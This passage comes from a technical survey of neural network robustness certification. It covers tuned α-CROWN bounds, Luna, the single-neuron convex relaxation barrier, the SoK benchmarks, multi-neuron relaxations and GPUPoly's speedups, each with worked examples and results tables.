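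Joint tuning can still give tighter bounds than such a program. In a linear program, l and u must be fixed in advance because they determine the triangles. If they were variables, the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) would contain products and quotients of variables, and the problem would no longer be linear. Gradient ascent doesn't require linearity, so it can tighten l and u along with everything else.

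A second layer on top of the function f from the beginning shows the difference. Let the margin now be

ReLU(f(x) + 1) − ReLU(f(x)) − 0.8.

Since f is never negative, this equals 0.2 for every x. CROWN's slope of 1 puts f between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(f(x)) appears unstable and gets the upper line 0.5·f(x) + 0.25. The margin is then at least 0.5·f(x) − 0.05. What follows depends on how the certifier bounds f:

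| Method | Range for f | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN's slopes throughout | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.30 |
| Slopes tuned in the final pass only | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.05 |
| Linear program over the triangles | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.05 |
| All slopes tuned together | [0, 0.5] | 0.20 |

Tuning only the final pass gives the same bound as the linear program, and neither completes the proof. Joint tuning also raises the lower bound on f from −0.5 to 0. This makes the second ReLU stable, which removes its relaxation error, and the proof succeeds.

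Solving a linear program for f's own lower bound would also have given 0. Joint tuning has therefore given a tighter bound than a linear program whose pre-activation bounds were computed beforehand by a looser method, but not a tighter bound than solving a separate linear program for every neuron. Solving one for every neuron is too slow on all but small networks. Xu and colleagues note that most complete verifiers at the time took their pre-activation bounds from untuned linear bounds or from intervals.

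A plot over 200 gradient steps shows the same effect. At the start, the linear program's bound is much tighter than the bound from the untuned slopes, but the tuned bound soon becomes tighter than both. A new linear program built from the tuned pre-activation bounds then gives a slightly tighter bound still, so gradient ascent had not quite reached the best slopes for those pre-activation bounds yet.

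### What tuning gains on trained networks

Each gradient step repeats the whole bound computation and differentiates it, so 20 steps take more than 20 times as long as one CROWN run. Xu and colleagues estimate in their paper that the tuned bounds, computed on a graphics processor (GPU), can still be 10 to 100 times as fast as solving a linear program. On their poster for the paper, they put plain CROWN at about 100 times the speed of a linear-programming verifier.

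They tested the tuned bounds inside branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases by fixing unstable ReLUs as on or off and bounds each case separately. The networks were three convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers, called Base, Wide and Deep, with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. Each problem was to rule out one given wrong class in an ℓ∞ ball, with a limit of one hour on one CPU core and one GPU. Gradient ascent took up to 100 steps on the original problem and up to 10 on each later group of cases.

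One of their experiments isolates the effect of tuning the slopes by comparing two versions of the program. Both bound hundreds of cases at once on the GPU, but only one tunes the slopes. The baseline, BaBSR, uses linear programs. The table gives average times per problem.

| Problems | BaBSR | Untuned slopes | Tuned slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 s | 587 s | 12 s |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s | 1,470 s | 42 s |
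| Base, hard | 2,875 s | 3,014 s | 634 s |
| Wide | 3,326 s | 3,457 s | 375 s |
| Deep | 2,855 s | 2,999 s | 82 s |

With untuned slopes, the GPU gave no advantage over linear programs, because the bounds were too loose to settle many cases. Tuning the slopes cut the average time by factors of 5 to 49. Tuning also helped when the program bounded one case at a time, which took 94 seconds on the easy problems.

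The tuned version is faster than BaBSR because it spends less time on each branch. On the easy problems, where neither program timed out, it worked through an average of 2,589 branches to BaBSR's 585, but it processed about 220 per second compared with about one for BaBSR. On the hard problems, a GPU verifier based on a different decomposition of the linear program was just as fast as Xu and colleagues' program, at 628 seconds, but it took almost three times as long on the Deep network.

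Tuning the lower lines doesn't always certify more queries. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* applies both DeepPoly and α-CROWN to networks that reconstruct images from radio signals, to try to prove that the average pixel error stays below a threshold for all channel disturbances in a given range. On the largest network, which had been trained for the study to be less sensitive to its input, DeepPoly and α-CROWN certified the same 211 of 700 queries. The queries covered every combination of ten images, five noise levels, seven thresholds and two ways of describing the disturbance.

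The running times were also nearly equal, at about 0.10 seconds for DeepPoly and 0.11 for α-CROWN. α-CROWN stops once the bound meets the threshold. In all 211 successful queries, its first pass, which is equivalent to DeepPoly, met the threshold, so no tuning took place. In the other 489, tuning didn't bring the bound below the threshold. The thresholds were 0.025 apart, so some bounds may have become tighter without crossing one. By contrast, a single untuned pass was unlikely to settle the problems of Xu and colleagues, because even the easy ones took BaBSR hundreds of branches.

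### Luna: the same analysis, different bounds

Until 2026, practical implementations of α-CROWN existed only in Python. The main one is the auto_LiRPA library, which the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions rely on. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++ so that verifiers written in other languages could use the analysis without starting Python. They compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 competition, the ones whose operations Luna supports. Both programs ran 20 gradient steps with an initial step size of 0.5 and otherwise kept their default settings.

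The table gives the results on 40 CPU cores with a limit of 300 seconds per instance. The width is the distance between the upper and lower bounds on an output, averaged over outputs and instances, so smaller is better. The averages cover only instances that both programs finished.

| Benchmark set | Luna width | auto_LiRPA width | Luna time | auto_LiRPA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 867.42 | 882.90 | 1.41 s | 6.19 s |
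| cersyve | 4.27 | 4.38 | 1.23 s | 6.77 s |
| cifar100 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 44.88 s | 136.59 s |
| collins_rul_cnn | 35.80 | 35.98 | 3.57 s | 5.78 s |
| cora | 12,073.43 | 12,067.97 | 8.37 s | 9.53 s |
| linearizenn | 43.44 | 48.53 | 2.96 s | 6.59 s |
| malbeware | 5.42 | 5.42 | 4.26 s | 5.30 s |
| metaroom | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.68 s | 5.30 s |
| safenlp | 18.82 | 18.82 | 0.47 s | 5.10 s |
| sat_relu | 58.99 | 58.99 | 0.51 s | 5.13 s |
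| tllverifybench | 207.98 | 213.18 | 18.63 s | 45.03 s |

Luna's average bounds were tighter than auto_LiRPA's on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. The largest difference was 10 percent, on linearizenn, and the others were below 3 percent. Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887, with most of the difference on cifar100. On a GPU, both finished all instances, and Luna's bounds were tighter on six sets, equal on four and looser on one.

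Luna was faster on every set, but much of its lead on small networks comes from its shorter start-up time. On two tiny test networks, where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. These figures are close to the full running times on safenlp and sat_relu. Subtracting them from the CPU times as a rough correction would put auto_LiRPA ahead on malbeware, cora and three other sets. Luna's analysis would still be much faster on cifar100 and tllverifybench.

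α-CROWN specifies what to maximize but leaves much of the search open, so two sound programs can run the same analysis and get different bounds. After 20 steps, the slopes depend on the path the search took. According to LeCates and Wu, the order of operations, the hidden bounds used along the way and the accumulation of derivatives can lead the two programs to different local optima. They saw the largest differences on the acasxu instances with the narrowest bounds, where the derivatives are small and the search is most sensitive to these details.

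Luna also prevents hidden bounds from getting worse during the search. The search optimizes only the output bound, so a gradient step may loosen a hidden bound if this improves the output bound at that step. This can make more neurons unstable and loosen later bounds. Luna therefore stores the tightest range found so far for each hidden neuron and never uses a looser one. Replacing a looser bound with the stored one would normally make its derivative zero, and the slopes it depends on would stop changing. Luna avoids this by computing derivatives as if it had not replaced the bound.

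LeCates and Wu attribute the tighter bounds to this safeguard, the separately stored slopes and the waiting rule for nodes that feed several later ones. The waiting rule probably isn't a cause, because auto_LiRPA's published algorithm has it too. The comparison changes everything at once, so it can't show how much each of the other choices contributes.

A smaller average width also doesn't necessarily mean more proofs, because instances with very wide bounds dominate the averages. On metaroom, Luna's average is 0.16 over the 95 instances that both programs finished on the CPU, but 12.78 over all 100 on the GPU. A robustness proof requires the lower bound on a margin to be above zero, and an output whose bounds are hundreds of units apart can become several percent tighter without getting any closer to a proof.

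## Comparisons on the same networks: how much tighter relaxations gain

Even with all its slopes tuned, α-CROWN can at best match the bounds from linear programs over the triangle relaxations, solved separately for every neuron. How much this limit matters depends on how far it is from Fast-Lin's bounds and from the true minimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, measured both distances by solving the programs. The survey *SoK* later ran the fast certifiers, the linear programs and some exact solvers on one set of networks under a time limit.

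### The limit for relaxing one neuron at a time

The linear program can fail to prove robustness on the small network of Singh and colleagues. The network's neuron x7 is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and its true maximum is 2. If a margin equals 2.5 − x7, it is never below 0.5, so the network is robust. But the upper edges of the two triangles add up to x1 + 2, which reaches 3, so the linear program's lower bound on the margin is −0.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, each triangle allows an output of 1.5, while the ReLU's actual output is 1. The ranges of the ReLU inputs x3 and x4 are already exact, and changing the lower slopes can't help, because the bound on this margin depends only on the upper lines. The triangle is the smallest convex set around a single ReLU's graph, so no method that encloses each ReLU in its own convex set of inputs and outputs can prove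 robustness here.

Salman and colleagues show that the same limit applies to most of the fast certifiers of the time. The exact problem is to minimize the margin over the ball, with each activation function σ appearing as an equation y = σ(z). They replace each equation with two inequalities that keep y between a convex function below σ and a concave function above it. The tightest choice is the convex hull of the graph between l and u, the smallest convex set that contains it. For ReLU, the hull is the triangle. For tanh, its boundary consists of two straight segments and parts of the curve. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly each use one line below σ and one above, which gives a looser set, so with the same pre-activation bounds none of them can give a tighter bound than the program with the hulls.

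Methods that work with the dual problem reach the same limit. The dual of the relaxed problem has exactly the same optimum as the relaxed problem itself. It might seem better to take the dual of the exact problem, which contains the ReLUs instead of the triangles, and a method from 2018 does this. In that dual, the equations that connect the neurons become weighted penalty terms. Once the weights are fixed, the problem splits into one small minimization per neuron. For a ReLU, this means minimizing

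μz − λ·ReLU(z)

for z between l and u, where μ and λ are fixed numbers. This expression is linear in the point (z, ReLU(z)), and a linear expression has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull. The minimum therefore lies at a corner of the triangle, and the best dual bound is again that of the linear program. Salman and colleagues prove this for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over separate groups of neurons as well as for ReLU.

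They list three sources of error in such a relaxation. First, it treats the ranges of neurons in the same layer as independent. In the example above, x3 and x4 can each reach 2, but never at the same time, and the triangles don't account for this. Second, loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. Third, every unstable neuron adds some error. A method can pass the limit by reducing any of these. Branch and bound splits unstable neurons into cases, and semidefinite programs, a more general kind of convex optimization, relate the neurons of a layer to each other.

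### Measuring the limit

To compute the limit, Salman and colleagues solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one program for each rival class. They estimate that ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take about 11 days if the programs ran one after another at ten seconds each. They therefore spread about 100 million programs over a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time in total.

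They compared the limit with Wong and Kolter's algorithm, which gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. The networks had ordinary training, adversarial training, or Wong and Kolter's training for certification.

The first experiment measured robust error, the share of MNIST test images for which the network misclassifies some input in the ball around the image. An attack gives a lower bound on this share and a certifier gives an upper bound. An exact solver gives the share itself if it finishes, but it often reached its one-hour time limit, so the table gives a range in those cases. All the networks in the table have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

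| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Single-neuron limit | Fast-Lin bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
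| Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the best single-neuron relaxation removes between 18 and 45 percent of the gap between Fast-Lin's bound and the true robust error, so no choice of lines can close most of the gap. The exact solver is also the better tool on networks this small. It proved more images robust than the linear programs did in every row, even when it ran out of time on some images.

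With Wong and Kolter's training, the single-neuron limit removes more of the gap as ε grows, from 28 percent at ε = 0.1 to 78 percent at 0.2 and 95 percent at 0.3, where it is only a third of a percentage point above the exact value. Salman and colleagues give these gains little weight because they are at most 7 percentage points and the networks are already inaccurate at large ε. At ε = 0.3, the network misclassifies 39 percent of the unchanged test images. Still, the limit can be almost exact on some networks, so its looseness depends on the weights.

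The second experiment measured certified radii in the ℓ∞ norm on larger networks, for ten images from each dataset. The table gives averages for some of these networks. "Last program only" means a linear program bounds the margin using pre-activation bounds from Fast-Lin. The last column is the attack distance divided by the single-neuron limit.

| Network | Training | Fast-Lin bounds | Last program only | Single-neuron limit | Attack | Ratio |
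|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | Ordinary | 0.0142 | 0.0151 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | Ordinary | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
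| MNIST, small convolutional | Wong and Kolter | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, deeper convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0061 | 0.0064 | 0.0088 | 0.0433 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0243 | 0.0265 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Wong and Kolter | 0.0673 | 0.0723 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 2.0 |

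Across all the trained networks tested, the limit found by linear programming exceeds Fast-Lin's average radius by 5 to 43 percent on MNIST and by 8 to 22 percent on CIFAR-10. The smallest gains are uncertain because the search for the linear programs' radii stopped at a tolerance of 5 percent of Fast-Lin's radius. On the small convolutional MNIST network with Wong and Kolter's training, the gain is exactly 5 percent, the same size as the tolerance.

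On the deeper MNIST networks, most of the gain comes from solving the programs for the hidden layers. For an ordinarily trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, solving only the last program increases the radius by 5 percent, while solving all of them increases it by 33 percent. This fits the earlier results for CROWN and α-CROWN, where tighter pre-activation bounds could matter more than a tighter relaxation of the last step.

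The distance from the limit to the attack is larger. Salman and colleagues put it at a factor of 1.5 to 5 for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 with Wong and Kolter's training. *SoK* describes the factor of 1.5 to 5 as the gap to complete verification, but this experiment measured the gap to an attack. The true radius may be smaller than the attack distance, so part of the gap could come from the attack missing closer adversarial examples. In the first experiment, however, the attack found 93 to 96 percent of the robust errors on the networks that the exact solver solved. If attacks do about as well on the larger networks, most of the gap comes from the relaxation.

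CROWN's gains over Fast-Lin on the networks of Zhang and colleagues were about as large as the gains from the tightest single-neuron relaxation here. The networks differ, but this suggests that choosing better bounding lines already achieves much of the gain possible with single-neuron relaxations.

### Training and size change the ranking

*SoK* benchmarks seven CIFAR-10 architectures, three fully connected and four convolutional, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons. Each architecture was trained twice, once with adversarial training and once on CROWN-IBP bounds, both with ε = 8/255, the same ℓ∞ distance as in the test. The benchmark measures certified accuracy, the share of 100 fixed test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves robustness. Each method had 60 seconds per image, and a timeout counted as a failure.

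The first table gives the results after adversarial training. The last column is the share of images the network still classified correctly under attack, so it is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

| Network | Intervals | Fast-Lin | CROWN | DeepPoly | Linear programs | Branch and bound | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNNa | 0% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 19% | 22% |
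| FCNNb | 0% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 23% |
| FCNNc | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| CNNa | 0% | 3% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 8% | 34% |
| CNNb | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| CNNc | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| CNNd | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41% |

Interval bounds certify no images here. CROWN and DeepPoly give identical results and certify at most five more images than Fast-Lin. On the two smallest networks, the linear programs certify no more images than CROWN. Methods that relax one neuron at a time gain little from extra precision at this ε. On larger networks, all the methods certify only a small fraction of the images that survive the attack.

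The zeros for the linear programs on larger networks are mainly due to the time limit. According to *SoK*, solving all the programs for one image on a typical CIFAR-10 network takes hours to days. With unlimited time, the linear programs would in theory certify at least as many images as Fast-Lin, CROWN or DeepPoly.

After CROWN-IBP training, the order is almost reversed:

| Network | Intervals | Fast-Lin | CROWN | DeepPoly | Linear programs | Branch and bound | Correct under attack |
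|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNNa | 27% | 25% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| FCNNb | 25% | 18% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 23% | 26% |
| FCNNc | 30% | 19% | 22% | 22% | 0% | 22% | 34% |
| CNNa | 34% | 26% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| CNNb | 35% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| CNNc | 38% | 7% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| CNNd | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31% |

Intervals now certify within four images of the upper limit on every network. They need the least computation, so the time limit hardly affects them, but time alone can't explain their better results. On FCNNb, the linear programs and intervals each certify 25 images, while CROWN and DeepPoly each certify only 20. The linear programs can never give a looser bound than intervals, because the triangle lies inside the box that intervals use. The sloping lower lines in CROWN and DeepPoly may fall below zero, which can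 make their bounds looser than those from intervals. CROWN-IBP training may produce weights for which this matters, much as DiffAI training favoured DeepZ over DeepPoly.

CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with a single backward pass, also works as a certifier and does well on these networks. It certifies 32 percent on CNNc and 25 percent on CNNd, while full CROWN certifies zero on both. But on the adversarially trained networks, it certifies 9 percent on FCNNa and nothing on the other six. A certifier that needs less computation is therefore a good choice only if training has kept its bounds tight.

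Some differences in the table come from the implementations, not the bounds. CROWN and DeepPoly give the same bounds apart from ties, but on CNNc with CROWN-IBP training, CROWN certifies no images and DeepPoly certifies 7 percent. On CNNd, Fast-Lin certifies none, while the equivalent method of Wong and Kolter certifies 5 percent. In each case, one implementation probably finished within 60 seconds and the other did not.

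Training for certification lowers ordinary accuracy. After adversarial training, CNNd correctly classifies 66 percent of the unchanged images and 41 percent under attack, but no method certifies any image. After CROWN-IBP training, it correctly classifies 46 percent of the unchanged images and 31 percent under attack, and intervals certify 28 percent.

*SoK* also collects the best certified accuracies in peer-reviewed papers up to August 2022. These results come from different networks, so they compare whole combinations of training and certification. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best result is 34.97 percent with intervals and 33.38 percent with the family of Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the figures are 93.10 and 92.98 percent. Intervals, the looser relaxation, therefore do slightly better at large ε, possibly because their bounds change more smoothly during training,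 which makes gradient descent easier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly family reaches 60.5 percent, the highest of any method with a deterministic guarantee, and no result with intervals is among the top five.

The survey ranks the methods from loosest to tightest as intervals, zonotopes, the DeepPoly family, and linear programs. Only the linear programs' position is guaranteed. The order of the other three can change, as the tables show for intervals and a one-input network showed earlier for DeepZ and DeepPoly.

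*SoK* concludes that none of these relaxations can certify nontrivial robustness on networks with more than ten layers, because the errors grow from layer to layer. For small networks, it recommends complete verifiers, which it estimates can handle up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers after ordinary training, and about 100,000 neurons after training for certification.

### Which functions a relaxation can analyse exactly

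If the ranking depends on the weights, there may be a different network that computes the same function and is easier to certify. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues study how far this can go. An analysis is exact, or precise, if its bounds equal the true range of the output.

A network for the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how the relaxations differ. For x between −1 and 3, the true range is [0, 3]. Direct calculation gives these bounds:

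| Relaxation | Bounds on \|x\| |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] |
| Fast-Lin's lines | [−0.5, 3] |
| DeepPoly's lines | [−1, 3] |
| Triangles | [0, 3] |

Intervals overestimate the maximum because they allow both ReLUs to be large at once. The sloping upper lines avoid this because the slopes 0.75 and −0.25 partly cancel. The triangles give the exact minimum because they keep the edge at zero for both neurons, while Fast-Lin and DeepPoly replace that edge with a sloping line for at least one of them.

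Earlier work had shown that for some convex, continuous, piecewise linear functions of one variable, no ReLU network has an exact interval analysis. Baader and colleagues show that more precise relaxations allow exact analysis of networks for a larger class of these functions. A more precise relaxation can also allow exponentially more such networks for the same function. This could make it easier for training to find one, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will.

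With several inputs, even the triangle is not enough. Baader and colleagues prove that networks with an exact triangle analysis cannot express the class of multivariate functions that are convex, monotone and piecewise linear. The maximum of two numbers belongs to this class, and it is easy to see where the difficulty comes from. For a and b between 0 and 1, the network a + ReLU(b − a) computes their maximum, which is at most 1. The triangle gives

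a + 0.5·(b − a) + 0.5 = 0.5·a + 0.5·b + 0.5,

which reaches 1.5. Computing the maximum as half of a + b + |a − b| leads to the same bound.

This result limits what training can achieve with single-neuron relaxations, but it applies only to exact analysis. A network can still have bounds that are close enough for most proofs, like the MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method at ε = 0.3. The theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy a network must lose to have nearly exact bounds.

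### Relaxing several neurons together

The first example of this section, with the margin 2.5 − x7, needs information about two neurons at once. As x1 and x2 vary, the pair (x3, x4) stays in the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2, but using a separate triangle for each neuron allows the whole square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. Over the diamond, the two ReLU outputs satisfy x5 + x6 ≤ 2. Adding this inequality to the linear program raises the margin bound from −0.5 to 0.5, its true minimum. kPoly, which uses the k-ReLU method, and its successor PRIMA look for such inequalities over small groups of neurons. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, kPoly certified 506 regions, compared with 316 for the single-neuron certifier RefineZono, according to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021). *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reports proofs for up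 to 14 percent more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30 percent more with sigmoid and 34 percent more with tanh. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially, so these methods approximate the joint sets and limit how many inequalities they keep. In the 60-second benchmark of *SoK*, kPoly's method proved three more images than DeepPoly on FCNNb with CROWN-IBP training (23 instead of 20), but none on FCNNc or the three largest convolutional networks.

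A method can also pass the limit while still treating one ReLU at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so the neuron's output depends on all the values entering the sum instead of on the sum alone. For x5 = ReLU(x1 + x2), the triangle gives x5 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1. The tightest convex set over the square of inputs gives two inequalities, x5 ≤ x1 + 1 and x5 ≤ x2 + 1, whose average is the triangle's upper edge. Similarly, x6 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding x5 ≤ x2 + 1 gives x5 + x6 ≤ 2, which again completes the proof. The number of these inequalities can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical methods search for the most useful ones. One of the paper's two algorithms adds them to fast bound propagation, and in the paper's experiments it surpassed the best possible single-neuron method of the older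 kind.

Joint relaxations are not always exact. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the barrier to multi-neuron relaxations, which remain incomplete for general ReLU networks. But the paper proves that they can become complete in two ways. One is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, which cannot make single-neuron relaxations complete. The other is to divide the input region into convex pieces and certify each piece separately, which also works for single-neuron relaxations but requires more pieces.

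## GPUPoly: what backward substitution costs and how it is made faster

CROWN and DeepPoly run a backward pass for every hidden neuron, which probably explains why full CROWN certified no images within the time limit on the largest network in the *SoK* benchmark. GPUPoly, a 2021 version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, speeds up these passes and skips those that can't improve the result. Other methods shorten the passes or replace them with intervals, which loses some precision.

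### Counting the multiplications

In a network with L layers of at most n neurons each, an ordinary forward run multiplies a vector by one n × n matrix per layer, which takes about n²L multiplications. Backward substitution for a single neuron multiplies a row of n coefficients by one matrix per earlier layer, so it also takes at most about n²L. There are up to nL neurons to bound, so the total is of order n³L².

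With L = 6 and n = 1,000, plus 1,000 inputs and a small output layer for ten classes, a forward run takes about 6 million multiplications. In backward substitution, the ranges of the first layer follow directly from its weights. The second layer takes one product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the third takes two, and so on up to five for the sixth. These 15 products take a billion multiplications each. DeepPoly and CROWN keep separate coefficients for the lower and upper bounds, which doubles the total to 30 billion, about the same as 5,000 forward runs. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples this total, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

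In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues liken the running time of a backward bound pass to that of a gradient pass. Their comparison covers one pass from the output, with all pre-activation bounds given. For nine margins in the example, that pass takes 9 × 6 million = 54 million multiplications, less than 0.2 percent of the total. Nearly all the work is in the passes that start from every hidden layer to compute the pre-activation bounds. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GPUPoly, includes those passes when it describes backward substitution as requiring more computation and memory than backpropagation.

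Memory is the other limit. A pass between two layers of 50,000 neurons each needs 2.5 billion coefficients if the program stores the full matrix. In single precision, the lower bounds alone would take up 10 of the 16 gigabytes on the GPU used in the GPUPoly experiments.

### How GPUPoly saves work

GPUPoly uses DeepPoly's lines, and Müller, Serre and colleagues report that it is as precise as DeepPoly. Its guarantee also covers floating-point rounding. Accounting for this rounding doubles the memory GPUPoly needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

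The coefficients for one neuron's bound form one row of a matrix, and no row depends on the others. GPUPoly can therefore perform backward substitution for all the neurons in a layer at once by multiplying matrices, which suits a GPU. If the matrix is too large for the GPU's memory, GPUPoly processes the rows in chunks.

In a convolutional network, most entries of these matrices are zero, and a neuron's nonzero coefficients lie in a patch of the previous layer. The patch grows as the substitution moves backward. If it is W neurons wide and the next convolution has filter width f and stride s (the distance between neighbouring filter positions), the new width is

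(W − 1)·s + f.

Tracing back from one neuron through a filter of width 3 and then one of width 2, both with stride 1, gives patches 3 and then 4 neurons wide. With filters of width 3 and stride 2, the widths are 3, 7 and 15, so the patch can soon cover most of a layer and the saving shrinks. GPUPoly computes each patch's size and position in advance and multiplies only the coefficients inside it. The CPU version of DeepPoly also skips zeros, but it stores an index with every coefficient, and this scattered data is poorly suited to hardware that applies one instruction to many neighbouring numbers. Standard machine-learning libraries don't exploit the patches, and implementations built on them ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons.

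Residual networks contain blocks with two parallel branches. GPUPoly substitutes back through each branch separately and, like auto_LiRPA, adds the coefficients where the branches meet.

GPUPoly also avoids many substitutions by first computing interval bounds for the whole network. If these show that a neuron is stable, DeepPoly treats its ReLU exactly, and tighter values of l and u would change nothing. In the small network with inputs x1 and x2, the interval for x7 is [0, 4]. Backward substitution would narrow this to [0, 3], but x9 equals x7 either way, so GPUPoly can skip that pass. The interval for x8 is [−2, 2], which leaves the neuron unstable, so x8 needs a pass.

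For the neurons that remain, GPUPoly regularly computes numerical bounds from the partly substituted expressions, using the ranges stored for the layer it has reached. It then removes the rows of all neurons that prove stable. After finishing a layer, it recomputes the intervals for later layers from the improved bounds, which may reveal more stable neurons there. In the worst case, no neuron drops out early and the checks add negligible time.

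### Measured speeds, and the exception

Müller, Serre and colleagues compared GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100 GPU with DeepPoly on a 14-core processor. They used ℓ∞ balls around the correctly classified images among the first 500 test images. The table gives median times per image, and the ratios are calculated from these medians.

| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly on CPU | GPUPoly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
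| MNIST 6×500 | 3,010 | Ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | Ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR10 6×500 | 3,010 | Ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR10 ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The text of the GPUPoly paper reports a speed-up of up to 250 times on ordinarily trained networks, but the medians in its table imply 900 to 1,900 times. Training affects GPUPoly's running time more than network size does. GPUPoly took less time on the DiffAI-trained ConvBig, which has 48,000 neurons, than on a fully connected network with 3,010. DiffAI training leaves few unstable neurons, so early stopping removes most of the computation.

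The same effect is stronger in the residual networks. The experiments on these networks used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training here uses projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Classified correctly | Proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
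| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

ResNet18 took about 23,000 times as long to verify after PGD training as after DiffAI training, although the perturbation ball was much smaller. At 397 seconds per image, the 823 images for the PGD-trained network come to about 90 hours. PGD training makes a network harder to attack but doesn't tighten its bounds, so intervals prove few neurons stable and most backward passes have to continue toward the input. A poster for the paper, by Serre, Müller and colleagues and also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, lists PGD-trained networks as the exception to GPUPoly's speed advantage, where it takes as long as DeepPoly. The comparison is probably with DeepPoly without early stopping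 on similar hardware, because the gains from parallel substitution don't depend on training.

The often-quoted runtime of 34.5 milliseconds is a median for an easily certified network with almost a million neurons. Early stopping usually succeeds on such networks, but when it fails, an image can take orders of magnitude longer. This network also classifies only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly.

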